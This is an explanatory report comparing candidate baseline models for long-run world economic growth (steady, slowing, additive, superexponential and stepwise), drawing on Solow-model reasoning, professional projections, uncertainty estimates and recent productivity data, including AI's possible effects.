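# Which growth model should be the default forecast for the world economy?

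## What is being forecast, and the candidate baselines

Long-run growth forecasts estimate how much the world economy will produce several decades from now. Climate modellers and people who study the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) both use them, the latter because any claim about whether AI will change economic growth needs a view of how the economy would otherwise grow. The historical record supports more than one such view. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, compares two trends. Output per person in the most advanced economies has risen by about 2 percent a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. Over the past 10,000 years, however, the growth of the world economy as a whole has sped up a great deal. A forecast of very fast growth that seems extraordinary given the first trend may not seem so given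 the second.

### Gross world product and its parts

Gross world product (GWP) is the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world economy produces in a year. To add countries together, statisticians convert their output into one currency, usually with either market exchange rates, which are simpler, or purchasing power parities. Purchasing power parities adjust for the same haircut or meal costing less in a poor country than in a rich one, so they give more weight to poorer economies, many of which grow faster. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) uses them for its headline figure. Its *Statistical Appendix* (2026), published in April, put world growth in 2025 at 3.4 percent on that basis and 2.9 percent at market exchange rates. If that half-point gap lasted until 2100, the first series would end up more than 40 percent above the second.

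In its October update, the IMF gives slightly higher figures of 3.5 percent growth for 2025 and a forecast of 3.1 percent for 2026 and 3.4 percent for 2027, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

GWP divided by world population is output per person, or GDP per capita. The growth rates of the three are tied together by arithmetic:

(1 + GWP growth) = (1 + population growth) × (1 + growth of output per person)

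At low rates, output growth is roughly the sum of population growth and growth in output per person. Statistics Times puts population growth at 0.84 percent for 2025 (in *World population*, which draws on United Nations data) and 0.83 percent for 2026. Subtracting these rates from the IMF's figures leaves growth in output per person of about 2.6 percent in 2025 and 2.3 percent in 2026. The average over a longer period is lower, at 1.9 percent a year, based on the World Bank estimates reproduced in Statistics Times' *Gross World Product per capita*, which show world output per person at constant prices rising from $11,257 in 1990 to $21,405 in 2024.

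Population growth is contributing less to GWP growth. It peaked at 2.28 percent a year in 1963, and the UN projects that it will fall to 0.5 percent by 2046 and below zero by 2084. IISD's *Global population to peak this century* puts the projected peak at around 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s, followed by a slight fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. GWP growth will therefore slow over the century even if output per person keeps growing at its present rate.

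Growth of output per person has two parts. Frontier growth occurs in the countries with the most advanced technology. Catch-up growth is the faster growth of poorer countries as they adopt technology and capital already in use at the frontier. The difference is roughly visible in the IMF's April table, where output per person rose in 2025 by 1.6 percent in advanced economies and by 3.4 percent in emerging and developing ones. Catch-up growth ends when a country has caught up. Japan is the usual example, and Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, cites it as a reason to expect that fast growth elsewhere will also be temporary. Frontier growth has no such built-in end. Roodman notes that output per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7 percent a year since 1820.

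What drives the frontier is harder to measure. Economists commonly write output as

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where K is capital (machines, buildings and so on), L is labour, and α is a number, often about one third, that reflects how much capital contributes. A is total factor productivity (TFP), the output beyond what measured labour and capital account for. Nobody observes TFP directly. Economists calculate its growth as what remains of output growth after they subtract α times the growth of capital and (1−α) times the growth of labour. If output grows by 3 percent, capital by 3 percent and labour by 1 percent, then TFP has grown by about 1.3 percent. Economists use this remainder as a measure of technology, although any error in measuring the other terms ends up in it as well. It matters for long forecasts because, in most of the models that Davidson found behind projections to 2100, technology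 alone determines the long-run growth of output per person. Extra machines cannot do the job, since each one adds less than the last when the number of workers and the state of technology stay fixed.

### Compounding and the two thresholds

Small differences in growth rates compound into large differences in output. An economy growing at a constant annual rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, or roughly 70 divided by the percentage rate. The table below applies four rates to the 24 years from 2026 to 2050. The last column starts from world output per person of about $27,000 in 2026, at purchasing power parity, and assumes 10 billion people in 2050, slightly more than the UN expects.

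| Growth of GWP per year | Doubling time | GWP in 2050 (2026 = 1) | Output per person in 2050, in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 35 years | 1.6 | 36,000 |
| 3 percent | 23 years | 2.0 | 46,000 |
| 7 percent | 10 years | 5.1 | 114,000 |
| 30 percent | 2.6 years | about 540 | about 12 million |

The 3 percent row is close to the world's recent growth rate. By Roodman's figures, GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, which implies growth of 3.7 percent a year.

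Annual growth of 7 percent is a little over twice the current rate and doubles output every decade. Some countries have sustained it through catch-up growth. China, for example, averaged 8.3 percent a year from 2008 to 2017, according to the IMF. World growth came close in 2021, at 6.7 percent, but only because output had fallen by 2.7 percent the year before. Growth averaged 1.9 percent over the two years. Crossing a 7 percent threshold is therefore informative only if growth stays above it for several years.

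Davidson defines explosive growth using a threshold of 30 percent a year, a number that comes from the debate about AI. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had defined transformative AI as AI that drives GWP growth to 20 to 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the present rate. At 30 percent, the economy would grow more in three years than it now does in a generation. A forecaster can therefore expect AI to raise world growth substantially, even to 7 percent, and still reject explosive growth.

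### What a null hypothesis does

A baseline forecast is like a null hypothesis in statistics, the claim that a researcher retains until the data make it hard to believe. We keep the baseline until evidence justifies replacing it, so its main function is to determine where the burden of proof lies. It need not be anyone's best estimate of what will happen, just as a juror who privately thinks the defendant probably did it must still acquit if the prosecution has not proved its case.

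Davidson's report shows how the choice of default determines who has to justify their forecast. Cotra had put the probability of transformative AI at about 50 percent by 2050 and about 80 percent by 2100, and Davidson wanted to know whether economics gave strong reasons to dismiss such numbers as too high. If 3 percent growth is a firm default, it does, and the burden of proof falls entirely on those who expect a jump. If the default is the 10,000-year acceleration, those who expect growth to stay near 3 percent have to explain why the acceleration is over. Davidson calls these the standard story and the explosive growth story, and adds an "ignorance story", in which growth has risen before for reasons we understand poorly and we should not rule out another rise, so both sides have to argue for their forecasts.

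A baseline also differs from a median forecast, which is the outcome that a forecaster thinks reality is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. Two people can share a median and still disagree about much of what matters for planning. Suppose someone gives a 70 percent chance to growth of 3 percent a year until 2050 and a 30 percent chance to growth of 30 percent a year. Their median is an economy twice today's size, the same as that of someone who expects 3 percent growth and considers a jump impossible, but their mean is about 160 times today's size.

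A scenario, by contrast, describes what would follow if certain conditions held, and it need not come with a probability. In practice, forecasts can be hard to distinguish from scenarios, as the IMF's work in 2026 shows. According to Global Times' *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026), the October figures assume, among other things, that the Strait of Hormuz, closed by war, reopens in March 2027 and that conditions are broadly back to prewar levels by that October. The fund also assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate. China Daily's *IMF lowers global growth forecast for 2026 to 3.1 pct* (2026) reported that in April, when the conflict made it difficult to settle on consistent assumptions, the IMF issued a "reference forecast" instead of its usual baseline. The IMF uses "baseline" to mean a central projection under stated assumptions, whereas this report uses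 it to mean the null hypothesis.

A null hypothesis is useful only if it is specific enough to fail. "GWP will grow by an average of 3 percent a year from 2026 to 2050" is much easier to prove wrong than "Growth will continue much as usual." Davidson's standard story is deliberately broad, covering everything from a marked slowdown to a rise to 4 percent a year. It can be compared with a forecast of 30 percent, but it is too broad to help anyone decide between steady growth and a slowdown.

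### Inside and outside views

One way to choose a baseline is to look at how similar cases turned out. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in 1979 that people tend to neglect this outside view and forecast from the particulars of the case in front of them, the inside view. Planners of a tram line, for example, will add up the expected time for each stage without checking how long other cities' tram lines took. According to Roodman, Kahneman and Tversky found that forecasts become more accurate when people supplement the inside view with the outside view.

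An outside view takes its frequencies from a set of past cases, called the reference class. The class is fairly obvious for tram lines, which offer many cases, but there is only one world economy, so a forecaster has to decide how to divide its history into cases. One possible class is the years since 1820, and another is the last 10,000 years. A third consists of the rare transitions between economic eras, such as the agricultural and industrial revolutions. These classes lead to different forecasts, and this report weighs them at the end, after presenting the evidence for each.

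The outside view can favour the less conservative forecast, as it does in Roodman's paper. The inside view there is that world growth will converge to 2.5 percent a year or less, because population growth is slowing, catch-up growth will fade, and frontier growth has been steady for two centuries. The outside view is a statistical model of GWP since 10,000 BCE, which projects explosive growth. But one could equally take the industrial era as the reference class, count how often frontier growth has moved far from 2 percent, and arrive at steady growth as an outside view, so the labels don't determine which forecast is better. Roodman claims only that the friction between the two views can be instructive, not that the outside view should dominate.

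### The candidates

Five baselines are in contention. An equation that Roodman takes from a 1960 paper on population by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot is a convenient way to see how four of them are related:

growth rate of GWP = s × GWP^B

Here s is a constant, and B, the scale effect, measures how strongly the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. If B is zero, growth is exponential, meaning the economy grows by a constant percentage each year. If B is negative, the percentage growth rate falls as the economy gets larger. At B = −1, growth is additive, meaning the economy adds the same amount every year. If B is positive, growth is superexponential, meaning the percentage rate rises as the economy grows, and under this equation GWP reaches infinity at a finite date. The fifth candidate, stepwise growth, has long periods of growth at a constant rate, with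 a few jumps to much higher rates, so it does not fit the formula with fixed values of s and B.

Every candidate in the table starts at 3 percent growth in 2026 except the superexponential one, whose values come from a fit to the historical data. The slowing-growth candidate uses B = −0.5 only as an illustration.

| Baseline | GWP in 2050 (2026 = 1) | GWP in 2100 (2026 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2.0 | 8.9 |
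| Slowing | 1.8, with growth down to 2.2 percent a year | 4.4, with growth down to 1.4 percent |
| Additive | 1.7, with growth down to 1.7 percent a year | 3.2, with growth down to 0.9 percent |
| Superexponential | No finite value: Roodman's median date for infinity is 2047 | No finite value |
| Stepwise | 2.0 without a jump; 21 if growth jumps to 30 percent in 2040 | 8.9 without a jump; about 10 million if 30 percent lasts from 2040 |

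The largest entries show how far the candidates diverge, and when. They are not literal predictions, because an economy cannot become infinite, and something would interrupt 60 years of growth at 30 percent.

The first three are hard to tell apart for a long time. By 2050 the gap between steady and slowing growth is about a tenth of GWP, roughly the difference that choosing between market exchange rates and purchasing power parities would make over the same period. By 2100 the economy is twice as large under steady growth as under slowing growth, and nearly three times as large as under additive growth. The two candidates with faster growth may separate from the rest much earlier. But stepwise growth looks the same as steady growth until a jump begins, so a run of ordinary years is weak evidence against stepwise growth.

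The steady baseline can mean constant growth in either GWP or output per person. If GWP grows 3 percent a year, it increases 8.9-fold by 2100, the figure in the table. If output per person grows 2 percent a year and population follows the UN's projection, GWP increases only about 5.3-fold.

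## Steady growth at the industrial-era rate

The steady baseline assumes that the consistent long-run growth seen in the richest countries will continue. Charles Jones (2015), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, puts output per person in the United States at about $3,000 in 1870 and more than $50,000 in 2014, both in 2009 dollars. That is a nearly 17-fold rise, or about 2 percent a year on average. Economists often use the US to represent the frontier because its output per person has been at or near the world's highest for about the last century.

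### The record since 1870

Over this period the US adopted electricity, engines, computers and the internet, and its growth rate was never far from 2 percent for long. Even the Great Depression had little lasting effect. Output per person fell by nearly 20 percent in four years, but by 1939 it was passing its previous peak. The pattern has also continued beyond the 2015 data. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reproduces a newer chart by Jones, in which a line rising by 2 percent a year still describes the average well.

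Jones also gives averages by sub-period. The long periods run from one business-cycle peak to another, so that recessions do not distort them.

| Period | Growth of US output per person, percent a year |
|---|---|
| 1870–2007 | 2.03 |
| 1870–1929 | 1.76 |
| 1929–2007 | 2.23 |
| 1950–1973 | 2.50 |
| 1973–1995 | 1.82 |
| 1995–2001 | 2.55 |
| 2001–2007 | 1.72 |

Growth looks steady only over long periods. It averaged 2.06 percent in the first half of the twentieth century and 2.16 percent from 1950 to 2007, but shorter averages vary more. *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019) divides the years since 1900 into blocks of about 30 years and finds US growth of 1.4, 2.2, 2.5 and 1.5 percent. A forecast to 2050 covers less than one such block, so the record supports a range of roughly 1.5 to 2.5 percent better than exactly 2 percent. The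 lower averages since 1973 are the main evidence for the rival baseline of slowing growth.

One way to judge the baseline is to test it on past growth. A forecaster in 1929 who extended the average growth rate since 1870, 1.76 percent a year, to 2007 would have predicted a 3.9-fold rise in output per person. The actual rise was about 5.6-fold. The forecast would have been about 30 percent too low, which is a small error for such a simple method over 78 years that included a world war and the arrival of computers.

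Even very important inventions may not raise frontier growth, in which case we should expect the same of the next one. It is also possible that growth would have fallen without them. Liu and McKibbin (2025), in *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy*, follow later work by Jones in suggesting that a new general-purpose technology every few decades may account for the stability of growth. If so, AI could keep growth at 2 percent when it would otherwise be lower.

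World growth has a shorter and less steady record than frontier growth. The economic historian Brad DeLong estimates in *The Reality of Economic Growth* that world output per person grew by roughly 1 percent a year in the nineteenth century and about 2 percent in the twentieth. Population growth also sped up, from 0.6 to about 1.3 percent a year. GWP growth therefore roughly doubled, from about 1.6 to about 3.3 percent a year, so "3 percent a year" describes only the last hundred years or so.

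Average world growth can also stay level while growth rises in some countries and falls in others. Müller and colleagues compare members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, with the rest of the world. Between 1961–1990 and 1991–2017, growth in output per person fell from 2.9 to 1.4 percent in the OECD and rose from 2.1 to 3.0 percent elsewhere. For all countries together, it barely changed, from 2.1 to 1.9 percent. Faster catch-up growth offset slower frontier growth, but it cannot do so indefinitely.

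### Where the constant rate enters the Solow model

Most long-run projections descend from a model that Robert Solow and Trevor Swan published separately in 1956. It uses the production function from the previous section with technology written in a slightly different way:

Y = K^α × (Z × L)^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital and L is labour, as before. Z is technology, measured as the number of base-year workers equivalent to one worker today. It is TFP on a different scale, since A = Z^(1−α). If α is one third, 2 percent growth in Z corresponds to about 1.3 percent growth in TFP.

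Next, the model needs a rule for capital. People invest a fixed share i of output each year, and a fraction δ of the capital stock wears out, so

growth of capital = i × (Y/K) − δ

Labour grows at a rate n and technology at a rate g, both set outside the model. The economist takes n from population statistics and chooses g, usually based on past growth.

Output growth is then a weighted average:

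growth of output = α × growth of capital + (1−α) × (g + n)

When capital grows faster than g + n, output grows more slowly than capital, because only part of output growth comes from capital. The ratio Y/K therefore falls, which slows the growth of capital. When capital grows more slowly than g + n, the reverse happens. Either way, the growth rates of capital and output approach g + n, and the growth rate of output per worker approaches g.

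In this model, investing a larger share of output does not raise the long-run growth rate. If i is 24 percent, δ 5 percent, n 1 percent, g 2 percent and α one third, the economy settles with capital worth three years of output, about the ratio that Jones reports for all physical capital in the US. Output then grows at 3 percent a year and output per worker at 2 percent. If the country doubles its investment share to 48 percent, output growth jumps to 5.7 percent, then drifts back to 3 percent as capital accumulates and each extra machine adds less. The country ends up about 41 percent richer than it would otherwise have been.

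US data fit this picture reasonably well. Jones finds that output per hour in private business grew by 2.5 percent a year from 1948 to 2013. Changes in the ratio of capital to output contributed 0.1 percentage points, and changes in the make-up of the workforce, such as more education, contributed 0.3. Technology, measured as the remainder, accounts for 2.0 points, or about 80 percent.

The constant rate thus enters the model through g, and an economist who sets g to 2 percent gets 2 percent growth. In 1961, Nicholas Kaldor summarized twentieth-century growth in a few "stylized" facts, including sustained growth in labour productivity and a stable ratio of capital to output (Jones and Romer 2010). As Jones points out, economists designed all the modern growth theories with steady growth in mind. Their agreement with the record therefore adds no evidence for the steady baseline beyond the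 record itself.

### Long-run projections for the world

Liu and McKibbin surveyed 22 global projections from universities, banks, government agencies and international organisations. For 2025 to 2050, the projected growth of world output per person ranges from 1.04 to 2.72 percent a year and averages 1.87 percent. Adding the UN's population projection gives GWP growth of about 2.5 percent a year, so the typical professional projection is somewhat below steady growth at 3 percent. Liu and McKibbin find broad agreement that growth per person will be slower than in the last two decades, because of ageing populations, slower technological progress, weaker investment and stagnating education levels. For advanced economies the average projection is 1.40 percent, close to their growth since 2000.

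Most of the projections use a Solow-type production function, so much depends on the rate that the modellers choose for frontier technology. These are some of the choices that Liu and McKibbin report, along with their own:

| Projection | Horizon | Countries or regions | Assumed growth at the frontier, a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Treasury (2013) | 2050 | 155 | 1.7 percent, US labour productivity |
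| PwC (2017) | 2050 | 32 | 1.5 percent, US TFP |
| IIASA, a research institute in Austria (2017) | 2100 | 144 | 0.7 percent, TFP, in the medium case |
| OECD (2023) | 2060 | 48 | 1 percent, labour efficiency, in all countries eventually |
| Liu and McKibbin (2025) | 2050 | 18 | 1.4 percent, US labour productivity |

The rates are not all on the same scale: in the Solow model with a capital share (α) of one third, TFP growth of 0.7 percent implies growth of about 1.05 percent in output per worker, close to the OECD's figure. None of the projections derives its rate from a theory of invention.

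The Solow model by itself implies only that each country approaches its own long-run path, so modellers add an assumption about catch-up for poorer countries. They usually assume that technology grows faster in countries that are further behind. In the OECD's projection, growth in labour efficiency in every country converges on the global rate of 1 percent, closing 2.4 percent of the gap each year, so half of any difference disappears in about 29 years.

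The survey includes a World Bank model that the bank's researchers apply to one country at a time, without producing a single projection for the world. IMF forecasts mainly affect the early years. The International Energy Agency, for example, keeps its growth assumptions consistent with them in the short to medium term, then moves each region's growth towards a long-run rate.

Liu and McKibbin's model divides each region into six sectors and links the regions through trade and capital flows. In its baseline, China and several other Asian countries continue to catch up with the US in productivity, while Europe, Japan, Africa and Latin America do not. Between 2025 and 2050, output per person grows by 1.38 percent a year in the US, 1.14 percent in Western Europe and 2.69 percent in China. Ageing makes a large difference in some places, such as Japan, which would grow by 2.10 percent a year instead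 of 1.05 percent if its population and age structure stayed constant.

The projection also includes a scenario of rapid productivity growth from AI, in which US labour productivity growth climbs from 1.4 to 2 percent by 2030 and stays there until 2050. This raises US growth in output per person to 1.80 percent a year, which is only a return to the historical average.

The 22 projections are not all independent. A model at MIT and another at the OECD both take their baseline growth from the OECD projection in the table, and two US government agencies rely on the consultancy Oxford Economics. Liu and McKibbin describe such baselines as deliberately conservative about major technological breakthroughs. They think breakthroughs will probably happen, but that their nature is too uncertain to build into a projection. The projections therefore describe growth without a major break, and their agreement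 is weak evidence about how likely a break is.

### How uncertain the projections are

Müller and colleagues estimated the uncertainty from data on 113 countries, which account for 96 percent of world GDP, over 1900 to 2017. They first removed fluctuations shorter than about 15 years, such as recessions. They then split each country's output per person into a global factor, which all countries share, and the gap between that country and the global factor. The growth rate of the global factor can drift over time. The gaps tend to close, but the typical gap takes more than two centuries to halve. From the estimated model, they calculated a probability distribution for average growth.

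| Growth of output per person, percent a year | 17th percentile | Median | 84th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, next 50 years | 1.03 | 2.05 | 3.00 |
| World, next 100 years | 1.06 | 2.04 | 2.96 |
| OECD, next 100 years | 0.79 | 1.73 | 2.62 |
| Other countries, next 100 years | 1.11 | 2.10 | 3.04 |

The median growth rate is almost exactly the conventional 2 percent, but the range is wide. Over a century, people would become about three times richer at the 17th percentile, more than seven times at the median, and about nineteen times at the 84th percentile. There is a one-in-three chance that growth falls outside this range.

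The width of the range depends partly on judgement. The data contain little information about how far the long-run growth rate of the global factor tends to drift, so Müller and colleagues had to start from an assumption about it. Halving the assumed drift narrowed the 100-year range for the world to 1.45 to 2.87 percent, and raising it by half widened the range to 0.69 to 3.11 percent.

They also estimated the model with data up to 1977, 1987 or 1997 and compared its predictions with what followed. Growth of the global factor was below the median prediction in all six comparisons, between the 20th and 41st percentiles. This is weak evidence of a bias, because the periods overlap. The predictions from 1977 for individual countries were clearly too optimistic, since about half the outcomes fell in the lowest quarter of the predicted distribution. The later country predictions did reasonably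 well.

Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018), in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, reached a similar result by surveying experts and, separately, applying an econometric method. Their median for growth in world output per person from 2010 to 2100 is 2.1 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If the distribution is roughly normal, the 10th percentile is about 0.7 percent and the 90th about 3.5 percent. Christensen and colleagues note that both methods gave substantially more uncertainty than climate change studies usually assume. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, a National Bureau of Economic Research digest, gives a median growth rate of 1.5 percent for total US GDP, with a 68 percent interval from 0.7 to 2.3 percent.

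These ranges are useful for deciding whether 1 or 3 percent growth would be surprising, but much less useful for judging how likely a jump is. Under a normal distribution with Christensen and colleagues' numbers, growth in output per person averaging 7 percent until 2100 would have a probability of about four in a million. That figure depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution's upper tail, and we cannot determine how fat that tail is from a century of data without a jump.

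### Constant growth as a special case

Roodman objects that models like Solow's produce steady growth only because economists build it in. In the Solow model, capital grows through reinvestment, while technology grows at a rate set outside the model. If people can instead reinvest output in every input, including technology, Roodman finds that growth almost always speeds up or slows down. Steady positive growth occurs only at the exact boundary between the two.

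If we apply the formula from the previous section to output per person instead of GWP, growth is constant only if the scale effect, B, is exactly zero, and no known law makes it zero.

The knife-edge objection is strong against the claim that growth will stay at 2 percent forever, but weak against a forecast of about 2 percent until 2050, provided that B stays as close to zero as it has been at the frontier since 1870. The US record can rule out large positive or negative values of B but not small ones, and small ones make little difference to a medium-term forecast. If growth had been 2 percent in 1870, it would now be about 2.9 percent with B at 0.1 and about 1.5 percent with B at −0.1. Starting from 2 percent today, growth in 2050 would be 2.1 percent in the first case and 1.9 percent in the second. However, Roodman's estimate of B for the world economy since 10,000 BCE is 0.55, so anyone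 using the steady baseline still needs a reason to prefer the recent value.

Jones has proposed that population growth is the ultimate source of steady growth. More people produce more ideas, and populations can grow exponentially for biological reasons, so exponential economic growth would no longer be a coincidence. Roodman finds this sensible but notes that US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, with no comparable fall in the growth of output per person. Defenders can answer that the number of researchers grew much faster than the population. That would help explain past growth, but future growth would then depend on whether research can keep expanding once the population stops growing.

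Another possible reply is that a regularity can be reliable before anyone can explain it. Sailors could predict the tides before Newton explained them. But without an explanation, we don't know what conditions the regularity depends on or whether they will last. Solow made a related point in 2000, writing that the steady state is a reasonable place for growth theory to start but "may be a dangerous place for it to end" (quoted in Roodman).

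### A short and selected sample

The record of steady growth is also short compared with economic history. For Western Europe and the United States together, Jones reports output per person of about $590 in the year 1, $1,240 in 1820 and $26,200 in 2006, in 1990 dollars. Growth averaged 0.15 percent a year from 1500 to 1820, 1.24 percent from 1820 to 1900, and 1.94 percent from 1900 to 2006. Jones regards steady frontier growth as a central fact about the last 150 years but calls it misleading as a description of earlier periods.

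The forecaster of 1929 did well by extending the recent trend. One who did the same in 1820, using the average since 1500, would have predicted about $1,600 per person for 2006 and been wrong by a factor of 16. The method works only until the era changes, and the earlier trend would not have shown that a change was coming.

Some of the steadiness of US growth is probably luck. We look at the US because it became and remained a leader, and countries that stay rich are likely to have avoided long periods of poor growth. Müller and colleagues make a similar point about the OECD, whose membership partly reflects having stayed rich. Even so, average growth across the OECD has been less steady than in the US, ranging from 1.2 to 2.9 percent over their four periods. Selecting a leading country matters less for the average rate, since the frontier is by definition wherever the leading countries are.

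For a forecast to 2050, the most relevant cases are periods of similar length, and there have been about six 25-year periods since 1870. Frontier growth made no lasting jump in any of them. That is evidence for steady growth, but six cases cannot rule out moderately unlikely events. Even if the chance of a jump were 10 percent in every period, there would be a slightly better than even chance of seeing none in six. The record is therefore good reason to expect growth near 2 percent in a typical period, but much weaker reason to dismiss a 10 percent chance of a jump.

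In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, despite 150 years of growth at roughly 2 percent. But he expects tasks that are hard to automate to delay the gains.

### Why steady growth must end eventually

In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky argues that the present growth rate cannot last another 10,000 years. After 8,200 years of 2 percent annual growth, the economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Karnofsky calculates that our galaxy contains about 5 × 10^69 atoms by dividing a high estimate of its mass by the mass of a hydrogen atom. Nobody could get beyond the galaxy in that time, even at the speed of light, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

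The economist Robin Hanson had made the same argument using a faster growth rate. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes his calculation that an economy doubling every 15 years would grow by a factor of 10^200 in 10,000 years. Energy would limit growth sooner. Karnofsky cites a calculation that energy use growing at 2.3 percent a year would require the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

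A better song or medicine can use the same atoms as a worse one, so perhaps economic value could keep growing without more material. Karnofsky addressed this objection, which some readers had raised, in a follow-up, *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. In the original essay, he grants that we can imagine technology supporting several world economies per atom, but thinks it would require a transformation of society far beyond anything in history. Even if people got a trillion times more value from each atom than his limit allows, growth at 2 percent would use up the difference in about 1,400 years.

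The argument therefore shows that steady growth is temporary, but it is less clear how much this should affect a forecast for this century. If steady growth were equally likely to end in any year before the limit 8,200 years away, the chance of its ending by 2100 would be about 1 percent. Karnofsky puts more weight on how recent the present era is, a couple of hundred years out of thousands of years of civilisation. If we suppose instead that we are observing a 200-year-old era at a random point in its life, the chance that it ends by 2100 is about 27 percent. The limits of physics do not determine which assumption is better, or whether growth would fade into stagnation, speed up until it reaches the limits much sooner, or end in a catastrophe. Karnofsky does not consider stagnation the most likely of these, because growth has sped up over the long run.

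## The productivity slowdown and growth by constant amounts

The last fifty years are the hardest part of the record to reconcile with the steady baseline, which assumes a constant percentage growth rate. US growth slowed in the early 1970s, recovered for about a decade from the mid-1990s, and then slowed again. If productivity grows by constant amounts, we should have expected roughly this slowdown, because each increase is a smaller percentage of a higher level.

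### The slowdown and the latest figures

As given earlier, growth of US output per person fell from 2.5 to 1.8 percent a year after 1973. For later periods, output per hour worked (labour productivity) is a better guide because it excludes changes in how much people work. It grew by roughly 3 percent a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, the only burst of growth since the 1970s according to *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026). In the nonfarm business sector, which covers most of the private economy, growth then fell to 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019. It has averaged 2.2 percent since late 2019, according to official figures in *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (The Tribune, 2026).

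TFP growth slowed too. In *Additive Growth* (2022), Thomas Philippon fits a trend to a widely used TFP series for US businesses, and the trend's growth rate falls from about 2 percent a year in the early 1950s to 0.5 percent after 2010. Other rich countries slowed more than the US, partly because they had finished catching up, and average growth across the OECD fell by about half after 1990.

Recent figures are better. In the third quarter of 2026, US output per hour was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. It rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent during the quarter, but quarterly rates are too erratic to be very informative. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put the rate at 4.9 percent for the third quarter of 2025. For the fourth quarter, the Bureau first announced 2.8 percent, but had revised this to 1.8 percent by May. Its annual estimates, as revised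 in November, are 3.2 percent for 2024 and 2.3 percent for 2025, according to *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, an article in the Polish newspaper Parkiet.

Economists disagree about how much of the productivity pickup AI explains, but even the more favourable estimates are modest. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find small effects on aggregate productivity so far. They think the pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI, and they note that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

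Jason Furman, a former chief economic adviser to a US president, is more optimistic. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯 2026), written for the Chinese outlet Yicai, reports his estimates that labour productivity has grown 2.1 percent a year since the end of 2019 and that AI has contributed perhaps 0.5 percentage points in total over the period. Six and a half years of growth at 2.1 instead of 1.5 percent add about 4 points, so even on Furman's estimate AI would explain only about an eighth of the improvement.

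The same article quotes Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD, who calculates that the gains of 2024 and 2025 did not come from TFP and that TFP has fallen in 2026. Frey also cites a San Francisco Fed measure that adjusts for how hard people and machines are run, which rose by only 0.2 percent over a year. These findings are compatible with rising output per hour, because extra capital raises output per hour without raising TFP. Companies increasingly mention AI when discussing productivity with investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), but that is better evidence of what managers expect than of what their firms produce.

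### Why growth slowed

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon argues that inventions such as electric power and the internal combustion engine changed daily life in ways that can happen only once. After a home gets electric light and running water, better lamps and taps add much less. If Gordon is right, the fast growth of the mid-twentieth century was exceptional and we should not expect it to return.

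Some other sources of past growth were also one-time gains. Philippon points out that the US may not be able to repeat the twentieth century's expansion of schooling. He also cites Hsieh and colleagues (2019), who estimate that better use of talent, especially among women and black men, can explain 20 to 40 percent of the growth in US labour productivity over about 60 years. Gordon's argument explains why the old inventions stopped adding to growth, but it is weaker as a forecast because it must also assume that no later invention will matter as much. Someone in 1900 could have wrongly claimed that no later invention would matter as much as steam power.

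Another possibility is that growth slowed less than the statistics suggest. GDP values most goods at market prices, so it largely misses the benefit of services that people use for free. *We don’t believe the productivity numbers about AI*, an opinion piece from the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, gives the example of free calls on Messenger and WhatsApp. About four billion people use such services, and a Facebook source once told one of the think tank's writers that a couple of hundred engineers worked on the calls. The statistics include the engineers' hours but no sale to the users. The piece suggests that some of AI's benefits go unmeasured in the same way.

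This is a good reason to think that GDP understates living standards, but a weaker explanation of the slowdown. Statisticians also undercounted the value of earlier new goods, such as antibiotics and electric light, and a constant error would lower measured growth equally in every period. To explain the slowdown, the error must have grown a lot. If true growth had stayed at 3 percent from 2007 to 2019 while measured growth was 1.5 percent, the output missed by 2019 would equal nearly a fifth of measured output, on top of whatever statisticians were already missing in 2007. The think tank does not estimate how much the error has grown.

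The shift to services could also slow growth. Suppose productivity grows by 3 percent a year in goods industries and 1 percent in services. If services rise from half of spending to 70 percent, average growth falls from 2 to 1.6 percent even though no industry has slowed. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii 2025) cites León-Ledesma and Moro (2020), who built a model with these two sectors and used it to explain growth across countries. However, spending shifts gradually, which fits a slow decline much better than the sudden slowdown of the 1970s or the surge of the late 1990s. Productivity also doesn't always grow faster in goods industries. In US manufacturing, it grew at an annual rate of only 0.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, although a single quarter is weak evidence.

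The most hopeful explanation is the productivity J-curve, in which a new general-purpose technology first lowers measured productivity and later raises it. Suppose a firm's 100 employees make 100 units a day. The firm assigns five of them to reorganise the work around a new tool, and output falls to 95. Measured productivity drops by 5 percent, because statisticians count the five employees' hours but don't count the new procedures as output. If all 100 employees can later make 110 units, measured productivity rises by 16 percent from its low, although it is only 10 percent above the starting point.

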